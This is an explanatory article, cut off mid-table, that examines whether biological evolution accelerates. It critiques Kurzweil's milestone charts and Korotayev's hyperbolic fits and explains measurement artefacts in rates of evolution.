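# Does biological evolution accelerate? Evidence, mechanisms and the inference to technology

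## What would it mean for evolution to accelerate?

Biological evolution is change in the inherited characteristics of populations over generations. It has gone on for at least 3.5 billion years, and for most of that time nearly all life was microscopic. Animals, forests, large brains and human societies came late and seem to have appeared in ever quicker succession. Some writers on the long-term future take this as evidence that evolution speeds up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends the idea in his law of accelerating returns, which claims that the rate of progress of any evolutionary process increases exponentially. Biologists, though, have no single measure of the speed of evolution. They track changes in teeth, DNA sequences, the number of species and much else, and one of these rates can rise while another falls.

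### Basic terms and the geological timescale

A mutation is a heritable change in an organism's genetic material. Fitness is an individual's expected number of offspring, and experimenters usually state it relative to an ancestor or a competitor. CSHL Press' *Glossary* to its evolution textbook describes natural selection as the process that makes genetic variants with higher fitness more common in a population. Genetic drift is random change in how common variants are, which occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, such as a species and the earlier populations it came from.

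Earth formed about 4.54 billion years ago, and the oldest known microbial fossils, from Australia, are about 3.5 billion years old. Geologists divide the planet's history into four eons. The Hadean ended 4 billion years ago, and the Archean, when all life was microbial, ended 2.5 billion years ago. The Proterozoic lasted until 539 million years ago. In that eon, oxygen built up in the air and cells with nuclei appeared, followed by algae and, near the end, the first animals. The Phanerozoic covers everything since and is divided into the Paleozoic (until 252 million years ago), the Mesozoic, when the dinosaurs lived (until 66 million years ago), and the Cenozoic. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old. Most animal fossils come from the Phanerozoic, so the richest evidence about the pace of evolution covers less than a sixth of the time since those Australian microbes lived.

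Errors in dates cause errors in evolutionary rates. In June 2026 the International Commission on Stratigraphy, which keeps the official dates, moved the start of the Olenekian, a short stage of the early Triassic, from 249.9 to 250.8 million years ago, and its end from 246.7 to 247.0 (*ICS International Chronostratigraphic Chart receives update 2026/06*, 2026). This lengthened the stage from 3.2 to 3.8 million years and, without any new fossils, lowered any evolutionary rate calculated across it by about a sixth.

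### Forms of growth

Much of the argument about acceleration concerns which curve a quantity follows. In the table, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, t is time, and c, k, a, b and K are constants.

| Form | Rate of change | Solution | Shape with a logarithmic vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = c | x = x₀ + ct | rises and flattens |
| Power law | dx/dt = bx/t | x = atᵇ | rises and flattens (for positive b) |
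| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | x = x₀eᵏᵗ | straight line |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) | bends upward, ever more steeply |
| Logistic | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K) | x = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e⁻ᵏᵗ) | nearly straight at first, then level at K |

A power law is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. A hyperbola is also a straight line on these axes if the horizontal axis shows the time left before the formula reaches infinity, because x is a power law of that time with an exponent of −1.

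Most of these forms belong to one family, dx/dt = kx^q. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013) recounts that Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used this equation for molecules that copied themselves before there were cells. Growth is linear when q = 0 and exponential when q = 1. When q = ½, x eventually grows roughly as the square of time, and when q is above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponent depends on how the copies affect one another. According to *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026), replicators that multiply independently grow or shrink exponentially, whereas strands that stick together in pairs hinder each other and grow more slowly than that. Hyperbolic growth (q > 1) requires replicators to help one another multiply, and *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators*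 (2018) connects it with autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction promote the reaction.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to mistake for each other, since both look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. Compare a quantity that doubles every 250 units of time with one that follows x = 1000/(1000 − t):

| t | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.33 |
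| 500 | 4 | 2 |
| 750 | 8 | 4 |
| 875 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 937.5 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 990 | 15.6 | 100 |
| 1000 | 16 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 500 units of time to double first, then 250, then 125, then 62.5, and so on, halving each time. These intervals add up to 1000, so the quantity becomes infinite at t = 1000. The exponential curve is ahead for most of the period, and the hyperbola overtakes it only at about t = 922. Even while the exponential curve is ahead, the two can be distinguished by their proportional rate, meaning growth per unit of time divided by the present level. This rate stays at 0.28% for the exponential curve, while for the hyperbola it rises from 0.1% at the start to 0.2% at t = 500 and 0.8% at t = 875.

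No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before the date when it would reach infinity, however well it fits the past. Exponential trends may also break down. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original proportional rate, so with noisy data it is hard to distinguish from an exponential.

### Growing populations, growing traits and a rising pace

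A bacterium that divides twice an hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. The population has grown exponentially, but if every cell is genetically identical to the first, it has not evolved.

A population evolves when its variants multiply at different rates. If one type grows faster than another by a fraction s per generation, the ratio of its numbers to the other's rises exponentially, as eˢᵗ after t generations, and its share p of the population follows a logistic curve, dp/dt = sp(1 − p). With a 1% advantage, the faster type needs about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. If a new variant then appears with a 1% advantage over that type, it also needs about 920 generations to spread from 1% to 99%. Exponential growth therefore drives each replacement without making successive replacements faster.

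Traits need a different yardstick. In 1949 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed one, in a paper now in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He divided the change in the natural logarithm of a measurement by the time it took:

rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

If Δt is in millions of years, the result is in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, per million years. A tooth that doubles in length over ten million years evolves at (ln 2)/10, or about 0.07 darwins. Haldane expected rates of one darwin to be exceptional in nature, and rates much below a thousandth of a darwin (a millidarwin) to be hard to measure. He noted that domesticated animals and plants have changed at thousands of darwins.

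Because the darwin is based on logarithms, it measures proportional change, and this can change which lineage counts as evolving faster. In the data Haldane used, sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs, went from 6 to 17 metres in 35 million years, while the horned dinosaurs went from 1.7 to 6.5 metres in 22 million. The sauropods gained more length per million years, about 0.31 metres compared with 0.22. But in darwins the horned dinosaurs evolved twice as fast, at 0.061 compared with 0.030.

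A trait evolving at a constant number of darwins therefore grows exponentially. For example, the height of one cusp on a horse's molar rose from 4.67 to 8.36 millimetres in the 16 million years between *Hyracotherium*, an early relative of the horse, and the later *Mesohippus*. The natural logarithms of these heights differ by 0.582, so the rate was 0.036 darwins. Had the cusp kept exactly that rate, it would have reached about 15 millimetres after another 16 million years and 27 after 16 million more. The gains per period would have been 3.7, 6.6 and 11.8 millimetres. A plot in millimetres would curve steeply upward, even though the proportional change per million years stayed the same. This growth therefore counts as acceleration if the measure is height in millimetres, but not if it is the logarithm of height.

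The phrase "an exponentially rising rate of change" has the same ambiguity. If the rate is measured in millimetres per million years, a constant number of darwins is enough to make it rise exponentially. If the rate is measured in darwins, the logarithm of the trait must grow exponentially, so the trait itself eventually grows faster than any ordinary exponential. The proportional rate of evolution increases only in the second case.

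Detecting a change in the rate of evolution requires measurements from at least three dates, because each rate is calculated from two. The horned dinosaurs averaged 0.061 darwins overall, but that average doesn't show whether their evolution sped up, slowed down or did neither. When Haldane split the record at an intermediate form, he found that the rate fell almost ninefold, from about 0.15 darwins over the first 7 million years to 0.017 over the next 18 million. Such comparisons need care when the intervals are unequal, because measured rates in darwins tend to be lower over longer intervals, as *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* (2006) points out.

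### What might be accelerating

Researchers could look for acceleration in at least eight places.

| Measure | Usual unit | Acceleration would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trait change | darwins, or standard deviations per generation | a higher rate in later periods |
| Sequence change | changed DNA letters per site per year | a higher rate in later periods |
| Species turnover | origins and extinctions per existing group per million years | higher rates in later periods |
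| Diversity | species, genera or families alive at one time | larger net gains per million years |
| Size | length or mass | larger gains per million years |
| Complexity | no agreed unit; stand-ins include genome length and number of cell types | larger gains per million years |
| Fitness | reproductive success relative to an ancestor | larger gains per generation |
| Spacing of major events | years between entries on a list | shorter gaps |

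Trait change, sequence change and turnover are rates, whereas diversity, size, complexity and fitness are levels. A level can rise for hundreds of millions of years at a steady or even falling rate, so saying that life has become more diverse is a weaker claim than saying that its diversity has grown at an increasing rate.

The eight need not agree. DNA can change while the body stays the same, since drift can spread mutations that have no effect on fitness. Diversity and turnover can move in opposite directions. If each genus in a group gives rise to new genera at a rate of 0.5 per million years and goes extinct at a rate of 0.4, the group grows at 10% per million years. If those rates later drop to 0.25 and 0.10, growth rises to 15% although turnover has fallen. Counts of genera also depend on where specialists draw the boundaries. Haldane observed that taxonomists had put the polecat and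 the ferret in different genera, though the two produce fertile hybrids. He knew of no viable hybrid between genera of flies or of amphibians. A genus of mammals may therefore not represent the same amount of evolution as a genus of flies.

Whether evolution appears to accelerate can depend on which dimension of a tooth is measured. Haldane followed the same horse molar through three successive intervals of 16, 14 and 5 million years. The height of the cusp changed at 36, then 100, then 86 millidarwins. The length of the crown's outer edge changed at 23, 37 and 8, the last statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ratio of height to length, which matters most for how the tooth wears, changed faster in each successive interval, at 13, 63 and 78. Other measures changed little from *Hyracotherium* to the modern horse. The formula that relates the length of the face in front of the eyes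 to the length of the skull kept nearly the same constants, and the ratio of the side toes to the cannon bone, a long bone of the lower leg, stayed the same except for one abrupt change. Haldane remarked that paleontologists are naturally drawn to the fastest-evolving traits, and measuring those gives a higher rate than measuring traits picked at random.

Whether evolution accelerates can also depend on the unit of time. Haldane thought generations were a more suitable unit than years if selection drives evolution, but that years were just as natural if mutation does. He guessed that a generation lasted at least two years in *Hyracotherium* and at most eight in *Neohipparion*, the last horse in his series. If generations lengthened from two years to eight, a trait that changed at a constant rate per year would have been changing four times as fast per generation by the end.

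Trends in size depend on whether one measures the largest organism or the typical one. The maximum length can rise repeatedly while most organisms remain bacteria. Fitness is also difficult to use as a measure because it is relative. A parasite and its host may both evolve quickly in response to each other without either gaining a lasting advantage.

Complexity is even harder to assess, because it has no natural unit and the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale chosen. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and it is unclear which of the two should be called "complexity". Haldane met a milder form of this problem with angles in bones, where the calculated rate of evolution changes if one measures the tangent of the angle instead of the angle itself. The problem hardly arises for a tooth, since millimetres are an obvious choice.

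Measuring acceleration by the spacing of major events requires the most judgement. Researchers must first decide what counts as an event and whether to list the origin of flowers, for example, as one event or several. Splitting a recent entry in two is enough to shorten the latest gaps.

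## Do lists of milestones show that evolution accelerates?

Kurzweil makes the best-known argument that evolution has accelerated for billions of years. He argues from dated lists of major events that the gaps between them have shrunk, and he offers a theory of why they should.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the theory in steps:

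1. Evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, which is a positive feedback.
2. The rate of progress of an evolutionary process therefore rises exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power.
3. As a process becomes more effective, more resources go into it. This second feedback makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially.
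4. Any one method, or "paradigm", provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential. A new paradigm then replaces it and the growth continues.
5. Biological evolution is one such process. Technology is another, which grew out of biology and continues it.

In Kurzweil's account, evolution builds up "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose, which for living things is survival. Biology began with cells, and DNA then provided a digital record of what had worked. Much later, a species that combined rational thought with an opposable thumb shifted the process from biology to technology. Kurzweil writes that the first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups first appear as fossils, major shifts took only tens of millions. Humanoids developed over millions of years and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds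 of thousands. After that, the pace became too fast for DNA-based evolution, and technology took over.

The step from feedback to exponential growth needs more support than this. Any positive q in dx/dt = kx^q is a positive feedback, but only q = 1 gives exponential growth. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, q may be well below 1, and the proportional rate of progress then falls even though every stage still builds on the one before. The third step fits computing, Kurzweil's own example, because better machines attract investment, but biological evolution has no obvious counterpart to that investment.

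The timings also can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. The tens of millions of years for the Cambrian are how long a burst of change lasted, whereas the billions of years are mostly the time before a change happened.

### Kurzweil's charts and the lists behind them

Kurzweil (2005) plots milestones in a set of charts in *The Singularity Is Near*, the first titled "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, and both are logarithmic. The events begin with the origin of life, complex cells, the Cambrian explosion, reptiles, mammals and primates, and end with the telephone, the computer and the personal computer. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gap between events shrinking from two billion years to fourteen.

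Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked events to fit the line, so he plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points formed a band with the same slope as the line, and he concluded that the trend doesn't depend on his selection.

The fifteen lists are not all independent, however. Two are by the physicist Theodore Modis, who built them partly from at least ten of the others. Modis merged similar events into clusters, which he called canonical milestones. The table below lists those from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, as they appear in Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). The last two columns are calculated from the dates.

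| Modis's milestone | Years ago | Years to the next | Gap as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First cells with nuclei, oxygen in the air | 2 billion | 1 billion | 50% |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| Cambrian explosion, plants and animals on land | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
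| First flowering plants | 139 million | 84 million | 61% |
| First primates, asteroid collision | 54.6 million | 26 million | 48% |
| First apes | 28.5 million | 12 million | 42% |
| First orangutan | 16.5 million | 11.4 million | 69% |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |

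The list goes on through burials, rock art, agriculture, writing, printing and the steam engine to the internet and the human genome, which Modis puts five years before 2000.

Some of Modis's dates look strange because they are averages. He puts the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago, though it struck 66 million years ago, and his date for the Cambrian explosion is more than 50 million years after the Cambrian period ended. Modis (2025) explains the procedure in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, which updates the human part of the list. He pools the events from all his sources, 128 of them in this case, and counts them in time bins that widen geometrically toward the past. Each cluster's average date becomes a milestone, so the First World War belongs to a milestone dated 1896 (104 years before 2000). The update also moves the domestication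 of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago.

Alexander Panov, another physicist, drew up his own list in Moscow at about the same time as Modis, and neither knew of the other's work. Panov's "phase transitions" begin with the origin of life 4 billion years ago, followed by an oxygen crisis (1.5 billion), the Cambrian explosion (590–510 million), the rise of the reptiles (235 million) and the rise of the mammals (66 million). The list continues with a burst of new apes about 22.5 million years ago, the first hominids and the first stone tools. The last entries are the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

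Korotayev, a Moscow scholar who fits mathematical models to history, compared the two lists and found that they share no sources. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

### A hyperbola instead of an exponential

Korotayev then asked which curve the lists follow. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones per year. He plotted the rates against the time remaining until some end date and looked for the end date that gave the closest fit to a power law. For Modis's list the answer was 2029, and the formula, with t as the calendar year, is

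rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The fitted exponent on the time remaining was 1.003, which he rounded to 1. For Panov's list, the fitted rate was 1.886 divided by the time remaining raised to the power of 1.01, with an end date of 2027. The R², the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for, was 0.999 for both fits.

The rate rises tenfold whenever the time left shrinks to a tenth. The formula gives about one milestone per million years for two million years ago, one per thousand years for 29 CE and one per century for 1829. This pattern is a hyperbola, and Korotayev points out that Kurzweil was wrong to call it exponential. The rate took two billion years to double after the origin of life, but only a hundred years after 1829.

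Kurzweil's second level of exponential growth does not remove the conflict, because it would require the proportional growth of the rate to double at fixed intervals. In the formula that growth is 1/(2029 − t), and its doubling time also shrinks from two billion years to a hundred. A hyperbola also goes to infinity, which Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls irrelevant to the discussion. He compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. So the charts he offers as evidence for an exponential law contradict it, at least if one takes their straight line literally.

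Korotayev goes further, concluding that a simple law has governed the growth of complexity on Earth for four billion years. He admits to many complaints about how Modis and Panov described, selected and dated their milestones. He changed his mind because their two unrelated lists gave almost the same equation, and because it resembled one that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had published in 1960 for world population growth.

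### What a close fit can show

Consider a list in which each event is half as far from some end point as the one before, for example 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. The first gap is 800 years, half of 1,600. The next is 400 years, half of 800. Since every gap is half the time remaining, the rate is always exactly

rate = 1 / (time remaining ÷ 2) = 2 / (time remaining)

Such a list has an exponent of exactly 1, an R² of exactly 1 and a constant of 2, whatever the events are. Modis's list comes close to this pattern. Each milestone from the Milky Way (the first entry in Korotayev's version of the list) to the internet is on average 2.1 times as far from 2029 as the next.

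The constant depends on where in each interval the rate is plotted, and Korotayev plots it at the start. In his graph of Panov's list, for instance, the collapse of the Communist bloc is not a point and is used only to calculate the rate for 1950. Comparing 2.054 with 2 is therefore fair, because the 2 for the halving list also assumes rates at the start. Had he used the middle of each interval, the halving list would have given 1.5. If each date is r times as far from the end point as the next, the constant is r/(r − 1) with rates at the start and (r + 1)/(2(r − 1)) with rates in the middle.

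| Each date is this many times as far from the end point as the next | Constant, rate at the start of the gap | Constant, rate in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.67 (Panov's own estimate for his list) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

Korotayev notes that the constant for Panov's list moves closer to 1 when each rate is placed at the middle of its interval. The constant depends on that choice and on how finely the author divides the past. An author who listed twice as many milestones would get a larger constant from the same history.

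The R² of 0.999 is largely due to the wide range of the data. Modis's rates run from one event in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a difference of eight orders of magnitude. The gaps in the table above vary from 34% to 75% of the time left, but on a logarithmic scale this wide, that variation barely affects the fit. Even 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic time axis of the same length typically give an R² of about 0.97. Such a fit mostly shows that the entries are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic axis. Errors in the dates also have little effect on it. Moving the taming of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago is a large correction to human prehistory, but it shifts the point only slightly on such an axis.

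Both lists are still more regular than random scatter. Modis's method probably contributes to this, because bins that widen geometrically merge events that lie close together on a logarithmic axis, so two milestones can rarely end up side by side. Panov's entries mostly coincide with the beginnings of named periods: the Paleozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the Neogene and Quaternary periods, then the Acheulean, the Neolithic, antiquity and the Middle Ages. Some of these boundaries mark real upheavals, but geologists and archaeologists divide recent time more finely partly because more rocks and tools survive from it.

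The evidence for the end date is even weaker. Shifting the date by thirty years makes no difference to the fit for an event a million years ago, so only the last few entries can determine it. With a constant of 2, each gap gives an end date equal to its starting year plus twice its length. Modis's gap from 1775 to 1900 gives 2025, the gap from 1900 to 1950 gives 2000, and the gap from 1950 to 1995 gives 2040. Panov, who used a different method on his own list, arrived at 2004.

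The agreement between the two lists rules out copying, but it can't show whether important events really became more frequent along a hyperbola. If they did, two people who sampled them independently could choose different events and still find the same curve. But they would also find it if both tended to choose events at roughly equal steps on a logarithmic scale.

A later study shows how readily the method produces hyperbolas. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, applied it to the early universe and found the mirror image, a rate inversely proportional to the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. Korotayev sees a deep symmetry in this. A more modest reading is that the events on that list are also spread evenly over a logarithmic time axis, in this case measured forward from the Big Bang. This spacing may well have a physical cause in the early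 universe, just as some models in which new things arise from combinations of old ones produce a similar curve for life and technology. But the fit alone doesn't show whether such a mechanism was at work.

There is also a question of what the curve measures. Kurzweil writes that order and complexity are what grow exponentially in the charts, yet the axes show only years. Korotayev counts every milestone as one additional level of complexity. Modis assumes that all his milestones are equally important, defines importance as the complexity added times the wait until the next milestone, and so obtains

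complexity added = importance / years to the next milestone

A milestone followed by a wait of 50 years therefore adds 20 million times as much complexity as one followed by a billion years. By Korotayev's count, the two add the same amount. Both figures come from the dates alone, not from examining organisms, genomes or societies, so neither is evidence that complexity itself has grown in the way described.

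### Unequal memory

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber assembled a list of this kind and then cast doubt on it. The list starts about 41,000 years before 2040 (2⁹ lifetimes of 80 years), when modern humans began to spread from Africa. Each later entry is half as far from 2040 as the one before, running from the bow and arrow and agriculture through writing, Greek democracy and the steam engine to the personal computer. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10%, but the entry for the year 1400 covers both the Mongol empire, which was at its height in the 1200s, and the Reformation, which began in 1517.

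Schmidhuber advises readers to treat the list cautiously because he was born in 1963, would like to witness the end point, and may have looked for patterns that suit him. He adds that the historians on whom Kurzweil relies are all contemporary and may share this bias. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have pointed to printing in the West around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each gap were half the previous one, the gaps would add up to 96 years and the sequence would converge in 1540.

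His explanation is that people may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. The events of two to four lifetimes ago get about as much space as those of four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second period is twice as long. A history book with one entry for the period from 100 to 200 years ago, one for 200 to 400, one for 400 to 800, and so on would reach the origin of life in about 25 entries, compared with 24 in Modis's list for the same stretch.

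Every such book would show the gaps halving, even if important events had always come at a steady rate. If one such event had occurred every million years since life began, there would be 4,000 to choose from, but a reader who saw only the 25 in the book would see a hyperbola with its end point near the year of publication.

Schmidhuber also mentions a different rule of forgetting, in which everything older than a given age shares an amount of memory inversely proportional to that age. If all entries take up equal space, the rate of remembered events would vary as the inverse square of their age. Korotayev's exponents of about 1 fit the first rule but not this one.

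Modis has raised the same possibility about his own work. In a 2012 essay, which he quoted at length in 2025, he wondered whether there was any acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that people a thousand years from now would even know what Facebook was. He thought the apparent acceleration could be explained by the fact that recent events are more familiar and fewer old ones stand out.

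Modis now has two answers. First, the few events that matter most over 700,000 years will probably keep their importance however long ago they happened. Second, his forecasts depend mainly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance on, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten an event of the first rank. The second answer may protect the forecasts, but it gives up most of the list, including everything about life before humans. The first assumes what is in dispute, since nobody knows how many first-rank events took place among microbes two billion years ago, and an event that left no trace can't be on anyone's list. Asking more experts doesn't solve this problem either, because pooling lists evens out individual errors in dating but doesn't remove a bias that all the authors share. The Nobel laureates who helped with the update also saw Modis's list first, and each proposed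 only one or two additions.

### Extending the line to the present

The blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI, complained instead that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that epoch-making inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

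In an emailed reply that Drum added to the post, Kurzweil wrote that a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes cannot be extended into the future, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. Kurzweil added that one may extend a trend only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only after checking that the process won't reach a limit. When the writer Kevin Kelly brought up Drum's version again, Kurzweil called it "utterly invalid" and said that the charts show only that acceleration has occurred.

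Kurzweil is right about the future, but Drum extended the line only to the month before he wrote, and the line does apply to the past. If the gap to the next event is always about half an event's age, an event from last month must have been followed by another about two weeks later. Any chart that counts back from the present has this property, and no real series of major inventions could come that quickly. Kurzweil therefore concedes in his reply that the straight line does not hold for recent decades.

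His own recommendation doesn't support the exponential law. With a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, Modis's rates bend upward instead of forming a straight line that one could extend.

Korotayev's end date of 2029 only postpones the difficulty. His formula gives one milestone every 12 years in 2005 and about one a year at the end of 2026. But he thinks the pace has already begun to slow, as population growth did from the early 1970s, and takes the end date as a sign of a turning point.

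### The cow's milestones

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers observes that the ancestors of cows went through similar taxonomic divisions and kept pace with the primates for the first few billion years of the chart. He asks whether they were also on course to the Singularity, and whether they still are.

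The milestones leading to the cow get closer together, much as those leading to humans do. Mammals appeared a little over 200 million years ago, even-toed hoofed animals roughly 55 million, the cattle and antelope family around 20 million and the genus *Bos* a few million. Farmers domesticated cattle about 10,000 years ago. The gaps shrink from some 150 million years to a few million.

This happens because biological groups are nested. A species belongs to a genus, the genus to a family and the family to an order, and each group is younger than the one that contains it. Kurzweil's first chart goes down these ranks almost in sequence: the class of mammals, the primates, the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Nesting guarantees only the order of the dates. If a lineage split at a steady rate and the list included every split, the entries would be evenly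 spaced. The gaps shrink when the list includes only a small fraction of the ancient splits and a larger share of the recent ones.

Modis's list narrows in the same way. It starts with the galaxy, moves on to all life, then to animals and land plants, and after the asteroid all 19 remaining entries concern apes or humans. Beetles, grasses, whales and songbirds are missing, though all have diversified greatly since the early dinosaurs. So the list may become more detailed only because its scope narrows.

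The law of accelerating returns is about any evolutionary process, and a lineage chosen for where it ended up, as the human lineage is here, can't represent the rest. A defender of Kurzweil could answer that the human lineage deserves special attention because it alone led to advanced technology. Kurzweil says something close to this when he writes that the charts show technology emerging smoothly from the evolution that produced its makers. This is reasonable as a description of one route through history, but it doesn't support a general law.

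### Telling acceleration from selective listing

These objections show that a list of this kind would look much the same whether evolution had accelerated or kept a steady pace, so deciding between the two requires other evidence.

One approach is to fix the rule for inclusion before looking at any dates. The five mass extinctions that paleontologists usually single out occurred about 445, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago. The gaps between them, 73, 120, 51 and 135 million years, show no sign of shortening. Five events are too few to establish much, and extinctions are not evolutionary advances. But researchers could apply the same kind of rule to every origin of flight, for example, or every move from water to land, in all groups and not just the lineage leading to humans. Specialists in bacteria, plants and insects could also list the milestones of their own organisms without knowing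 what the lists were for.

Another test would be to compare lists written in different centuries. If memory sets the end date, later lists should give later dates, whereas if real events set it, the date should be the same whenever the list was written. Henry Adams, the American historian, tried a calculation of this sort in 1909. Korotayev reports that one version gave 1921 and another 2025, so Adams can be cited for either side. A proper test would need to apply one method to old chronicles and encyclopedias.

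For life before humans, the best evidence would be measurements that don't depend on judging which events were important, such as the rate of change in a series of fossil teeth (measured in darwins), changes in DNA or the turnover of genera. These measurements are also biased, because younger rocks preserve more fossils and rates measured over short intervals tend to be higher, but researchers can estimate these biases and correct for them. Korotayev's formula can be compared with such data because it implies that the pace of evolution rose roughly a hundredfold between the start of the Phanerozoic, about 540 million years ago, and the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees.

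## Do organisms change faster now than in the distant past?

That hundredfold rise can be checked against measured rates of change in anatomy and DNA, which in many datasets do increase steeply toward the present. However, the recent rates in these datasets mostly cover short intervals, and short intervals tend to give high rates in any period.

### Measuring change in bodies and DNA

For fossils and living populations, researchers measure rates in darwins or in a related unit, the haldane. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation of the trait within a population per generation. If leg length in a lizard population has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres and its average rises by 1 millimetre in ten generations, the rate is 0.05 haldanes. Both units measure only net change, so a lineage that grows and then shrinks back to its original size has a rate of zero.

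Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* that most recent studies instead fit a model of how the trait changed between the two dates. The usual model is Brownian motion, a random walk in which the trait is as likely to increase as decrease at each step. Its rate is the variance that builds up among lineages per unit of time. Net change grows with the square root of time, so over a period a hundred times as long, a lineage typically changes only ten times as much.

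For DNA, researchers compare the same stretch in two species and count the sites that differ. A simple count misses sites that changed more than once, so they correct for these. The simplest correction, the Jukes–Cantor model, assumes that each of the four DNA letters is equally likely to change into any other. If a share p of the sites differ, the estimated number of changes per site is

d = −¾ ln(1 − 4p/3)

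When 30% of sites differ, d is about 0.38. If the species' last common ancestor lived 20 million years ago, the two lineages have had a combined 40 million years to change, so the rate is 0.38/40, or a little under 0.01 changes per site per million years.

Animals as distantly related as jellyfish and beetles don't share a structure, such as a tooth, that researchers can measure and compare. Researchers instead score many features, such as whether the animal has a gut, and estimate how often each one changed along the branches of the family tree. Fossils supply ages for some of the branching points, and a statistical model called a relaxed clock estimates the others while letting the rate of change differ between branches. However, comparing species determines only the product of rate and time. A branch with 0.2 changes per feature fits 20 million years at a rate of 0.01 per million years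 as well as 10 million years at 0.02, so errors in the dates cause errors in the estimated rates.

### Short intervals, high rates

In 1983 the paleontologist Philip Gingerich collected rates of change in form from laboratory experiments, living populations and fossils. The longest interval over which change was measured was about ten million times the shortest, and rates were higher over shorter intervals. Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) confirmed this pattern with a larger collection in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*. Harmon and colleagues showed that rates of DNA change and species formation follow the same pattern, although the DNA rates seem to level off over intervals longer than about two million years.

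Higher rates of change over shorter intervals are easy to mistake for acceleration, because the shortest intervals lie close to the present. Biologists can watch a population of fish for ten years, but successive fossil samples of a dinosaur are usually many thousands of years apart. Real acceleration would also make rates higher over shorter intervals that end today, because an average over the last ten million years would include slower times than an average over the last thousand.

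Acceleration toward the present can't explain why a short interval in the age of the dinosaurs should show faster change than a longer one containing it. Harmon and colleagues point out that collections containing only fossils also show this pattern of faster change over shorter intervals. They add that a real speed-up, whether from human disturbance or growing diversity, should be stronger in some places than in others, rather than consistent everywhere and over such long timescales.

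### An error divided by time

Errors of measurement may explain most of the pattern, according to O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*. If x₁ and x₂ are the logarithms of a trait at two dates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors in them, then

measured rate = |(x₂ − x₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)| / Δt

The errors can come from imprecise rulers, small samples or individuals that grew unusually large on good food. They should be no larger for specimens a million years apart than for specimens ten years apart, so dividing by Δt makes them look like rapid evolution when the interval is short. An error of 0.05 log units, or about 5% of a length, amounts to 50 darwins over 1,000 years but only 0.05 over a million. The table shows the effect of this error on the measured rate for a lineage that always evolves at 0.05 darwins.

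| Interval | Real change (log units) | Error (log units) | Measured rate (darwins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 50.05 |
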